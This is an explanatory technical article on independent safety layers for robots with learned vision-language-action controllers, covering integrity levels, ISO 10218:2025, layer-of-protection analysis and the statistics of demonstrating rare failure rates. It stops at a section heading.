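# Independent safety layers for robots with learned controllers: what they can and cannot guarantee

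## Safety layers, demands and integrity levels: the background

An independent safety layer for a robot is a set of sensors, logic and brakes, separate from the robot's main controller, that can stop or limit the robot whatever the controller commands. For example, a mobile robot arm might put away tools and parts in a workplace where people walk about. One computer runs a large neural network that turns camera images and a typed request into motion. A second, much simpler computer reads a laser scanner on the base and speed sensors in the joints, and stops the arm when someone comes too close while it is moving. This second computer takes no input from the network and has no information about the task.

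Engineers in process plants and machine building have methods for deciding how reliable that second computer, its scanner and its brakes must be. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates, to an order of magnitude, how often an accident will occur despite the protective layers. Safety integrity levels (SILs) are four bands of required reliability, with 4 the strictest. Both methods start from a list of things that can go wrong, with a rough frequency for each. A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor data, and often an instruction, into motion. For a robot with such a controller, parts of that list are hard to write and some of the frequencies are missing.

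### What a vision-language-action model takes in and puts out

The network in this example is a vision-language-action model. At each control step, it receives one or more colour images from the robot's cameras, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's own state (*MANGO*, 2026). It outputs an "action chunk", a short sequence of commands for the next moments of motion. The model in *AnolisVLA* (2026) has the same inputs and outputs for a mobile arm. Google DeepMind introduced a new model of this kind in November 2026, and Parada (2026) describes it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable.

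*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes at length how a model from the company Physical Intelligence turns a request into motion. The model has about five billion parameters. Four billion belong to a pretrained network that processes images and text, and 860 million belong to a smaller network, the "action expert", which generates commands to the joints or the hand in sequences called chunks. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the model produces another from fresh images. Other networks provide input to the model. One splits a request such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door", and another generates pictures of how the scene should look a moment later.

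The training objective contains no rule about safe motion. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average, over a large set of recorded episodes, of

log π_θ(actions | recent observations, context).

The model learns to give high probability to whatever motions the recordings contain, given the camera images and the prompt. Ai and colleagues deliberately include failed and clumsy episodes, labelling them with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a flag for mistakes, so that the prompt can specify high quality and no mistakes at run time. Their examples of mistakes are a missed grasp and the wrong subtask, so an episode in which the arm picks up the right cup while sweeping past somebody's face might well not be flagged.

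A conventional industrial robot runs a program, which an inspector can read to list the places the arm will go. A foundation-model robot has a learned controller that builds on a large pretrained model and accepts open-ended tasks, and no such program describes its behaviour. Ai and colleagues report that their model followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training, and that a person could talk it step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Nobody had to program the robot for this task, so there is no document that describes what the arm does near an air fryer.

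*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these robots cannot feasibly be specified or tested exhaustively, because tasks, constraints and surroundings combine in almost unlimited ways. It argues that hazards cannot be exhaustively specified either, because they depend on context. Handing over a knife can be dangerous in one situation and fine in another, and a soft toy is harmless until the robot sets it on a hot stove. A safety filter is an algorithm that alters a commanded motion as little as needed to stay inside a defined safe set. If that set is defined only by limits on distance, speed and force, the filter will allow both the dangerous handover and the toy on the stove. Detecting these hazards requires a semantic monitor, which judges whether an action is dangerous based on the objects,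 people and task involved.

The argument is weaker for purely physical limits. The arm's reach, its top speed and the mass it can swing stay the same whatever anyone asks it to do, so an engineer can still write exact rules about them without knowing the task. The safety layers on today's industrial robots consist largely of such rules.

### From sensor to safe state

Every safety layer of this kind is a chain. A sensor measures something, a logic unit compares the measurement with a limit, and an actuator responds physically. On the example robot these are the laser scanner, the safety controller, and the switches and brakes that cut power to the motors and hold the joints. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts everything the chain needs to work, including power supplies, as part of it. In its guidance for hazardous plants, from the early years of the current standards, HSE also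 warns that actuators are frequently the least reliable link. One remedy is to design them so that loss of power produces the safe result, as with a brake that springs shut when the current stops.

A safety function is one specified protective action that the chain performs, such as stopping the arm when a person comes within a set distance. The measurable condition that triggers it is called the trip condition, and the action itself is called a trip. A trip should leave the robot in a safe state, which for an arm usually means standing still, with drive power either off or on. For example, the emergency stop on current arms from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots stops the robot in a controlled way and then removes drive power, while the safeguard stop keeps the power on and monitors that the arm does not move.

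A demand is an event that requires the safety layer to act, and the demand rate is how often demands occur. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) points out that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, never formally defines the word. The paper interprets it as a predefined state or event that calls for a response. In its example, a vessel collects waste gas before a plant burns it off, and a demand occurs when the pressure reaches a set point, which happens two to five times a year.

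The trip condition is easy to predefine for the pressure vessel because the danger is the pressure itself, which a gauge measures. A demand and the trip condition are therefore practically the same event. With the robot, a demand can occur without meeting any trip condition. The scanner can register a person walking into the arm's path, which is a demand. But if the arm offers someone a knife blade-first, slowly and at a permitted distance, that is also a demand in any sense that matters to the person, and no trip condition is met. Here, coverage means the share of real demands that the written trip conditions detect in time. It differs from "diagnostic coverage" in the standards, which is the share of a circuit's own dangerous faults that its self-tests detect.

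The opposite error is a spurious trip, a trip when no hazard is present. It wastes production time and can create a new hazard. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives a railway example. After a false trip of the signalling, staff direct trains by hand for a while, and a wrong decision then can put two trains on the same section of track.

Safety layers can fail in two ways, and the difference affects what failure rate estimates can cover. A random failure occurs when a part wears out or breaks. Engineers can estimate its rate from records of similar parts and guard against it with a duplicate part or regular tests. A systematic failure is an error in specification, design or software that recurs whenever its conditions do. A duplicate does not help because it contains the same error, so HSE relies instead on disciplined specification, design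 and change control. Duplication also does little against a common cause failure, in which a single cause, such as a power fault, disables two supposedly separate layers. For this reason, engineers using LOPA credit only independent protection layers, which can each stop an accident sequence on their own and do not share failures with the cause of the sequence or with other layers.

As electronics have improved, systematic failures have become more important relative to random hardware failures. They are the greater concern in complex technology, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article by an Analog Devices engineer who sat on the standard's committee. A learned controller is an extreme case. Many of these models generate motion with some randomness, so a bad reach across a workbench may not recur on every attempt, but it is still a systematic failure,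 since no worn part caused it and replacing parts will not fix it.

### PFD, PFH and the four integrity levels

Reliability targets for a safety function depend on how often it has to act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes three modes of operation, which Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out:

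- In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year.
- In high-demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year.
- In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

In low-demand mode, a safety function is measured by its PFD, the average probability that it fails when a demand occurs. In high-demand and continuous modes, it is measured by its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of PFD or PFH.

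| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 function in low-demand mode fails on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands. In high-demand or continuous mode, it has one dangerous failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of uninterrupted running, averaged over many identical units.

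The waste-gas vessel shows how engineers arrive at such figures. Lundteigen and colleagues assume one pressure sensor, one logic unit and one valve, with rates of hidden dangerous failure of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The rates are hypothetical but close to those in industry handbooks. They add up to λ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A part that breaks at a random moment between two tests stays broken, on average, for half the interval τ, which gives

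PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

With a test every 2,439 hours, or about every hundred days, the PFD is 0.005. The PFH of the same chain is λ, regardless of the test interval.

On those figures, the same hardware falls in the SIL 2 band for PFD but only in the SIL 1 band for PFH. When demands are rare, a test will usually reveal a failed sensor before the sensor is needed, but when demands come every day, the sensor will be needed before the next test, so the test schedule can't be counted as protection.

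The two columns do meet. For low-demand functions,

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD,

where the hazard rate is how often the dangerous event gets past the safety function. At one demand a year and a PFD of 0.01, the hazard rate is 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is almost exactly the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on the right of the table. The product comes with a condition, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* makes plain in text from the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The safety function must be adequately independent of the equipment whose failures cause the demands. Where it is not, the true hazard rate is higher than the product.

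Process plants mostly work in low-demand mode, because a separate control system keeps the process steady and the safety layer acts only when that system fails or an event such as a fire occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that machinery mostly works in high-demand or continuous mode. Intertek adds that machinery standards can require this regardless of the developer's preference. A robot arm that people walk past all day belongs with machinery, though IEC 61511 would permit either measure for a high-demand function.

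A SIL applies to one specified function, never to a system or any part of one, according to the IEC text in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*. A robot's protective stop can meet SIL 2, but the term "SIL 2 robot" has no meaning. Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* explains that the standard separates the specification of what a function does from the specification of how likely it is to do it satisfactorily. The SIL measures only that likelihood, and the standard leaves what the function does to whoever designs the application. If the designer specified that the arm must stop for people within one metre, a SIL 2 rating means it very likely will. The rating is not evidence that one metre was the right distance, or that distance was the right thing to measure.

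A component's SIL can also be mistaken for the level of the complete safety function. Suppliers quote a SIL for scanners and logic units, and HSE accepts these ratings as useful evidence about a component but still requires a check that the complete function reaches its target level. One lower-rated part can make the function fall short. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a stop function with two parts in series, one for the arm and one for the gripper. The arm's part has the lower rating, and without failure rates for the individual parts, the whole function can be rated no higher than that.

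### Safety functions that industrial robots already carry

Industrial robots have long had safety functions, none of which depends on how the controller works. The governing standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including its gripper, surroundings and safeguards. ISO published a new edition of both parts in February 2025, but many summaries still describe the 2011 edition.

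Machine builders usually state reliability as a performance level (PL), a scale from a to e in the machinery standard ISO 13849. PL d covers the same range of PFH as SIL 2, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set one requirement across the board: PL d or SIL 2, in both cases with hardware that tolerates a single fault, which in practice meant redundant channels. The 2025 edition of the second part gives each function its own default level instead. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists these examples:

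| Safety function | What it does | Default level, ISO 10218-2:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous motion when a person presses the button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops hazardous motion when a protective device, such as a scanner, signals | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop unless a person holds a hand switch in position | PL d or SIL 2 |
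| Reduced speed | Holds speed below a set limit of at most 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer may depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop has a lower default level, plausibly because its electronics are usually less likely to fail than the person who has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. HSE puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at about one in ten, even in a well-designed system. Some manufacturers exceed the default. Universal Robots, for example, has PL d certification for both its emergency stop and its safeguard stop.

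Two further functions allow people and robots to share a space without a fence. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to a person and uses a formula for the minimum distance to slow or stop the robot before contact. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the threshold of injury. The 2025 edition limits both force and pressure, and, as IBF Solutions explains, it distinguishes a hand trapped against a surface from an upper arm that the robot pushes aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on the tool or workpiece. They come closest to addressing the knife problem, but they concern the moment of contact between robot and person and give no protection once the person has taken hold of the blade.

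The first part of the standard, which covers the robot itself, now divides machines into two classes, according to Ferraro and colleagues' description of its final draft. Class I is for weak robots, with at most 10 kg of moving mass, a speed of 250 mm per second and a force of 50 newtons. That force is below the onset of pain for every body area in the study behind the limit. Class I safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All other robots are Class II, and their safety functions still need PL d or SIL 2. If the base moves, its mass counts too, so most mobile arms will be in Class II, almost certainly including the example robot.

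Class II robots no longer need redundant channels, provided that the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 258 years of running. According to ELE Times, this limit came out of years of committee debate. It corresponds to a single channel built from parts with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years, with self-tests that find 90% of dangerous faults. The article's author welcomes the change because it allows newer sensors, such as three-dimensional cameras that measure depth by the travel time of light.

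On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume conformity with the legal requirements they cover. The second part does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access, according to ISO (2025), and this limit matters particularly for foundation-model robots. The standard covers a robot in a staffed workshop but not the same robot tidying a family's kitchen, where an assessor would have to justify each of these levels afresh.

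## Working out how much protection one robot task needs

An assessor with no default level to rely on has to work out how reliable the protection against a particular accident must be. Process plants mostly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for this. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and divides that frequency, typically by ten or a hundred, for each independent layer that could stop the accident. If the result is still higher than the company will tolerate, a safety function has to reduce it further, and the size of the reduction needed determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

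Several chemical companies developed the method internally in the 1990s. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recount how papers and discussion at an October 1997 conference led to a textbook, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety published in 2001 with Bridges and Dowell as principal authors. Some of the originators wanted a defense against early standards for safety systems, which would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence with little regard for a plant's other safeguards. LOPA gave companies a way to argue that those safeguards counted. The default levels in the 2025 robot standard resemble those early rules because they depend on the type of safety function and not on what else protects the person.

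LOPA's originators deliberately made its rules rigid. Fixed definitions of a cause and a layer keep the arithmetic simple and, if the analyst follows them, make the answer accurate to about an order of magnitude. If the layers are not independent, LOPA does not apply, and the analyst has to draw a fault tree or event tree that models the shared parts. Some of the originators expected analysts to use LOPA on 1 to 5% of the accident scenarios from a hazard review, mainly those that confused the review team. Some companies now require it for every scenario, which Bridges and colleagues consider overkill.

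Machine builders usually determine a SIL by scoring the risk instead. Operations Engineer's *Determining SIL in accordance with IEC 62061* describes the method used in the main machinery standard for SILs. The designer scores the severity of the injury, how often and how long people face the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is and how easily someone could avoid the harm. The combined scores give the SIL. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guideline on applying that standard, explicitly excludes LOPA. Scoring is quicker than LOPA, but it lets a designer score likelihood without writing down the rate that LOPA requires, so a missing rate is easier to overlook.

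### The steps of the calculation

The analysis starts with a description of the accident, from the loss of control to the injury. King (2015), in *LOPA*, collects incomplete descriptions from real assessments. One gives the size of a hole in an acetone pipe, but not the cause of the hole or the harm that follows. "The robot hits someone" also leaves out the cause and the injury. A usable description for the workshop robot would be that the learned controller commands a reach through the space where a person is standing, and the arm strikes the person hard enough to injure them.

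Other causes need their own rows, such as a joint sensor that drifts or a colleague who asks the robot to pass a knife. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 now covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. This adds more causes to the list. For a robot that takes typed requests, foreseeable misuse includes much of what people might type.

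Analysts can easily underestimate the consequence. Bridges and colleagues give the example of the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005. Most analysts would have expected a pool fire at worst. Instead there was a series of explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks, burned for five days and cost around £1 billion. With a foundation-model robot, the severity of a collision depends partly on what the gripper is holding, which depends on what somebody asked for.

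The company then sets the highest frequency it will tolerate for an accident of that severity. In a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, Ed Marszal, a member of the American standards committee for these systems since 1994, says that some countries set numerical limits for fatal accidents, while companies in the United States decide for themselves. Bridges and colleagues explain that most organisations set their targets by running LOPA or something similar on scenarios that experts already considered well protected. The targets are therefore as uncertain as those calculations.

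Next, the analyst estimates how often the cause occurs and justifies the estimate. King found an entry that put a control failure at 0.1 a year because the valve had not failed open in the last five years. Five years without a failure in one valve is weak evidence for a rate of one failure in ten years. Everything else in the row is a probability, including any condition that must hold for harm to follow, such as a person being within reach. Analysts call these conditions "conditional modifiers", and Bridges and colleagues frequently see people add inapplicable ones to bring the result down to the target.

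The credit given to each independent layer then depends on its probability of failure. That figure needs supporting evidence and must account for anything that could disable the layer. For example, several companies found that their pressure relief valves failed on 0.1 to 2% of demands. But the isolating valve beside the relief valve had been left shut 1 to 4% of the time, despite a tag marking it as sealed open. The committee that gathered these figures limited the credit for such an arrangement to a factor of ten unless a site can prove that its own is more reliable. The equivalent on a robot would be a scanner that somebody muted during maintenance and forgot to unmute.

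Analysts also rely too much on people to prevent accidents. King describes an assessment of an accident that could kill up to 16 people, in which the team credited a high-temperature alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk. The operator would have only a few minutes to act, and the instructions in the manual were to check some valves, with no mention of shutting off the heat. King would give the alarm no credit.

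The last step is a division:

required PFD = tolerable frequency / (cause frequency × PFDs of the other layers × probabilities of the conditions).

If several causes lead to the same event, the analyst adds their rows together first. King's worked example has three causes, which occur 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 times a year, or 0.9 in total. Two other layers fail on 10% and 20% of demands, and a condition necessary for the event holds half the time. Without the safety function, the event would occur 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.009 times a year. King's safety function has a PFD of 0.05, which reduces this to 0.00045 times a year. If the company tolerated only 10⁻⁴ a year, the function would need a PFD of about 0.011, near the strict end of SIL 1.

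### Two limits on credit for an ordinary control system

In a process plant, the basic process control system keeps the process running normally. In LOPA, it often appears as the cause of an accident and sometimes as a layer of protection. The learned controller has this role on the robot, and the procedure is the same even though the controller is a neural network. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box, so the usual methods for setting a SIL also work for AI. This holds for the consequences of a failure, but the analyst also needs the failure's frequency, which treating the controller as a black box doesn't provide.

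Under IEC 61511, an analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system that does not itself meet the standard. The rule appears in both the 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces, and the 2016 edition. Most operating companies round the figure to 0.1 failures a year and use it for every control loop.

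Marszal admits that the figure is pessimistic for most loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than plants seem to experience. Marszal still defends the figure because 10⁻⁵ per hour is where SIL 1 begins for equipment in continuous operation. Anyone who assumes a lower rate is in effect claiming to have a SIL 1 controller, and must design, test and document it as one. HSE likewise considers a control system safety-related once someone claims a lower rate to show that a risk is tolerable. Marszal adds that plant staff can change ordinary control systems with little formality, such as by switching a loop to manual, so component failure rates don't cover everything that goes wrong.

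The other limit applies when the control system serves as a protection layer. It can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of at most ten, and the 2003 edition required the factor to be below ten. In a second Kenexis episode, Marszal illustrates this with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the control system can turn the flame down to a minimum before the separate safety system has to shut the furnace off. The analyst can credit this protection with the factor of ten. But if the flow controller caused the drop, the protection probably relies on the same flow sensor, and the analyst should give it no credit.

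Both limits are at the weak end of SIL 1, one measured in failures per hour and the other in failures per demand. Both are meant to stop analysts from treating equipment as SIL 1 when it wasn't built to that level. The 2016 edition also lets one control system fill at most two roles in an accident scenario, either as the cause and one protection layer or as two protection layers. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support this, showing that two layers that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

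A neural network controller may well have learned to slow down near people. If someone stumbles into a path that was clear when the arm set off, an assessor could credit that behaviour with reducing the risk by up to a factor of ten, provided that somebody has specified, tested and documented it. If the controller's own motion is the danger, the assessor can give it no credit, because the cameras and weights that produced the mistake would also have to detect it.

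The figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour is easier to misuse. It is the lowest failure rate an analyst may claim, and a particular controller may fail far more often. For ordinary control loops the figure is cautious, because their actual failure rates are usually lower, according to Marszal. A new learned controller has no such record, so an analyst who enters 0.1 failures a year because that value is in the company's table has complied with the rule but has no evidence for the number.

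IEC 61508 explicitly requires evidence before a control system can be classed as not safety-related. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* summarises the conditions. The designer must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, show that the system achieves the assumed rate, identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from the safety system.

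The two middle conditions are hard for a learned controller to meet. If Kim and colleagues are right that nobody can list all of a foundation-model robot's hazards, the assessment depends heavily on how the assessor interprets "reasonably foreseeable". On a strict reading, a controller that fails either condition would count as safety-related, and its makers would have to develop the neural network to a SIL. The failure rate is easier to handle, because the designer can assume one high enough for a practical amount of testing to support and leave the rest of the risk reduction to the safety layer.

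### One unsafe approach every 100 hours

The figures in this example are invented. The workshop robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. On average, the learned controller makes one unsafe approach every 100 hours, which gives 40 demands a year. An unsafe approach here is an arm movement towards a person that would end in harmful contact if nothing stopped it. The company tolerates harmful contact at a rate of 10⁻³ a year for each robot, or once in 1,000 years.

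The definition of an unsafe approach follows IEC's guideline, under which the demand rate, for this purpose, is the rate of events that would cause harm without the safety function. This rate can be much lower than the rate at which the function trips. A scanner might stop the arm ten times a day for people who would have walked past unharmed, and none of those stops would count among the 40.

No other layer earns any credit. The learned controller is the cause. A colleague holding an emergency stop button would have about one second to react if the arm covered the last metre at one metre per second. There is no separate factor for whether a person is present either, since the definition of the demand already includes one. The safety function must therefore supply the whole reduction:

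required PFD = 10⁻³ / 40 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

The function must fail on no more than one in 40,000 unsafe approaches, which puts it in the SIL 4 band. If the analyst had used the customary frequency of 0.1 a year for the cause, the required PFD for the same robot and safety hardware would have been 0.01, which is only SIL 1.

Robot makers do not build to SIL 4. The protective stop in ISO 10218 defaults to SIL 2, and the machinery standard IEC 62061 defines only three levels. The best industrial chains reach SIL 3. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an emergency-stop design from Siemens, their employer, whose detection and logic together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. That rate is within the SIL 4 range, but both parts are rated SIL 3. A low failure rate for parts is not enough for SIL 4 because it leaves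 out most systematic failures. The figure also covers only equipment outside the robot. Ding and colleagues built a similar chain around a two-legged Unitree G1, but they had no failure rate for the robot's own part in stopping.

In a process plant, an analyst who gets a SIL 4 result normally goes back to the design. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers should avoid such functions where reasonably practicable and consider a safer process or additional layers, because the performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. For the robot, this could mean a lighter and slower arm whose contact does no harm, or a layout that keeps people out of reach. A second independent layer with a PFD of 0.01 would relax the requirement on the first to 2.5 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. The second layer would need its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the arm. One of the originators has seen organisations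 split a single safety function into two on paper and ignore the logic unit that both halves shared.

The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ looks more precise than it is. Bridges and colleagues put the usual uncertainty of a LOPA input at a factor of ten either way. Applying that to the 40 demands a year is enough to move the result anywhere from SIL 3 to beyond SIL 4. They consider any calculated accident frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year meaningless, and point to nuclear power, where licensing studies put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, but five publicly known meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years give roughly six in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the reactors that melted down were designed before such studies were routine. The example's target of 10⁻³ a year is at least in the range where Bridges and colleagues think a calculation can be meaningful.

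They also warn that the standard multiplication overstates the accident frequency when demands come more than twice as often as tests of the layer. With annual testing, that limit is two demands a year, and the example has forty. Working the same example in PFH gives a less strict target.

### Which inputs had data behind them

IEC 61511 requires the assessor to record the assumptions behind the analysis, including probable demand rates and equipment failure rates. For this example, the record would look like this:

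| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 4,000 hours a year | Invented, but a shift plan or the robot's log would supply it |
| Unsafe approaches | 1 per 100 hours | Invented, with no measurement behind it |
| Share of unsafe approaches that would cause harm if nothing intervened | All | True by definition, but a real count would have to apply the definition |
| Tolerable frequency of harmful contact | 10⁻³ a year | Invented; in practice a company's decision |
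| Credit for the learned controller | None | IEC 61511's approach to a control system that caused the demand |
| Credit for a person with a stop button | None | Judgement, from an assumed arm speed |

None of the three numbers in the division came from data. Handbooks and manufacturers do publish failure rates for sensors, logic units and other parts of the equipment that has to meet the target. The company can easily look up the operating time and can decide what it will tolerate. The rate of unsafe approaches is much harder to obtain, because it depends on the model, the workshop and what people ask the robot to do. Each tenfold change in that rate moves the required PFD by a full SIL.

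## Estimating how often the safety layer will be needed

Process engineers usually estimate how often a particular control valve will fail from the records of other valves. They can do this because a valve has one job, and companies have run large numbers of nearly identical valves for decades and recorded their failures. Even if King's single valve failed every other year on average, it would have about a one in twelve chance of running for five years without a failure. A company that recorded 50 failures among 100 similar valves over the same five years could estimate the rate at 0.1 failures per valve per year with reasonable confidence.

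An estimate can be borrowed only from similar equipment in similar service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this condition to any argument from past products, and add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. With a foundation-model robot, even the same robot's work in two different months may not be similar enough.

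The rate of unsafe approaches depends on where the robot works and what people ask of it, as well as on the controller. Similarly, in 1993 the same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A count of unsafe approaches in a workshop where people ask the arm to fetch spanners is a poor guide to the rate in a workshop where they ask it to hold a panel while they drill. Requests can also change at a single site as people learn what the robot can do and word their instructions more loosely.

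Unsafe approaches probably also cluster in time. If the controller fails to recognise a person crouching behind a trolley, it may fail repeatedly until the person stands up, and then not again for a month. The simplest statistical methods for rare events assume that each hour's outcome is independent of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption for self-driving cars and finds that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number of scattered failures.

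After a model update, the record of how often the robot needs its safety layer has to start again. Retraining can change billions of parameters at once, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that even repairing one known fault in a program may introduce a new fault of any size. After such a repair, the owners have to run the program for a long time without seeing the repair cause trouble before they can be highly confident that the program is at least as reliable as it was just before its last failure.

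Some demands are never counted, because if the arm hands over a knife blade-first and nobody gets cut, the log records a successful delivery. Even defined hazards are laborious to count, because the safety layer intervenes before the motion finishes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a monitor on a self-driving car, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on the model used. If the workshop robot's scanner stops the arm ten times a day, the analyst has to do about 2,500 reconstructions a year to find 40 demands.

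Laboratory trials of robot controllers don't show how often the safety layer will be needed, because they usually report the share of attempts that complete a task. If a robot completes 900 of 1,000 three-minute attempts, it fails 10% of the time, or twice an hour, but most of the failures may be missed grasps and dropped objects. The attempts add up to only 50 hours. Even if nobody saw an unsafe approach in that time, the true rate could, by the usual 95% standard, be as high as 0.06 an hour, or 240 a year on the workshop's schedule. And if the laboratory kept people away from the arm, the controller had no opportunity to make an unsafe approach.

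### What event-free hours can show

If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives

λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T.

After T hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 3/T per hour, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event with more than 95% probability.

The company in the example tolerates one harmful contact in 1,000 years of 4,000 hours each, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show by operation alone that the robot meets this limit without a safety layer, the company would have to run it for 12 million hours, or 3,000 robot-years, without a harmful contact. A single harmful contact during that time would raise the required total to about 19 million hours.

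*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that they do no worse, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

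A frequent event is much easier to measure. At one unsafe approach per 100 hours, observing 96 would take about 9,600 hours, which ten workshop robots could log in three months. With a controller this dangerous, the hard part is keeping the site, the requests and the model unchanged for those three months, and judging every stop. As controllers improve, collecting enough hours also becomes hard. At one unsafe approach per 100,000 hours, the same precision would take 9.6 million hours.

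Butler and Finelli made the same argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours, its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a test of 10,000 copies at once would run for 114 years, on average, before the first failure. They also considered fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one program with a record of six fixes, the trend implied that 23 faults would have to be fixed before the program met a similar target, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

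Littlewood and Strigini explain why this approach has limits. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, increasing the mean time to failure by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much testing. They also calculate that, for someone with no earlier opinion of the system, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. Anyone who needs a median time to first failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

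According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, calls the 400-year calculation for cars silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 workshop robots would log 12 million hours in three years. But they would have to keep the same model throughout, and they would work among people for those three years before anyone knew whether they were safe enough. In the same exchange, Strigini agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check on the best case, because a claim that lacks support even under ideal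 conditions is overoptimistic.

Simulation is another way to gather hours quickly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The question then is whether the simulator, and the software that judges each outcome, can be trusted. A simulator for the workshop robot would have to reproduce how people move around it and what they ask it to do, and nobody knows either well enough.

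### What evidence from before the test can add

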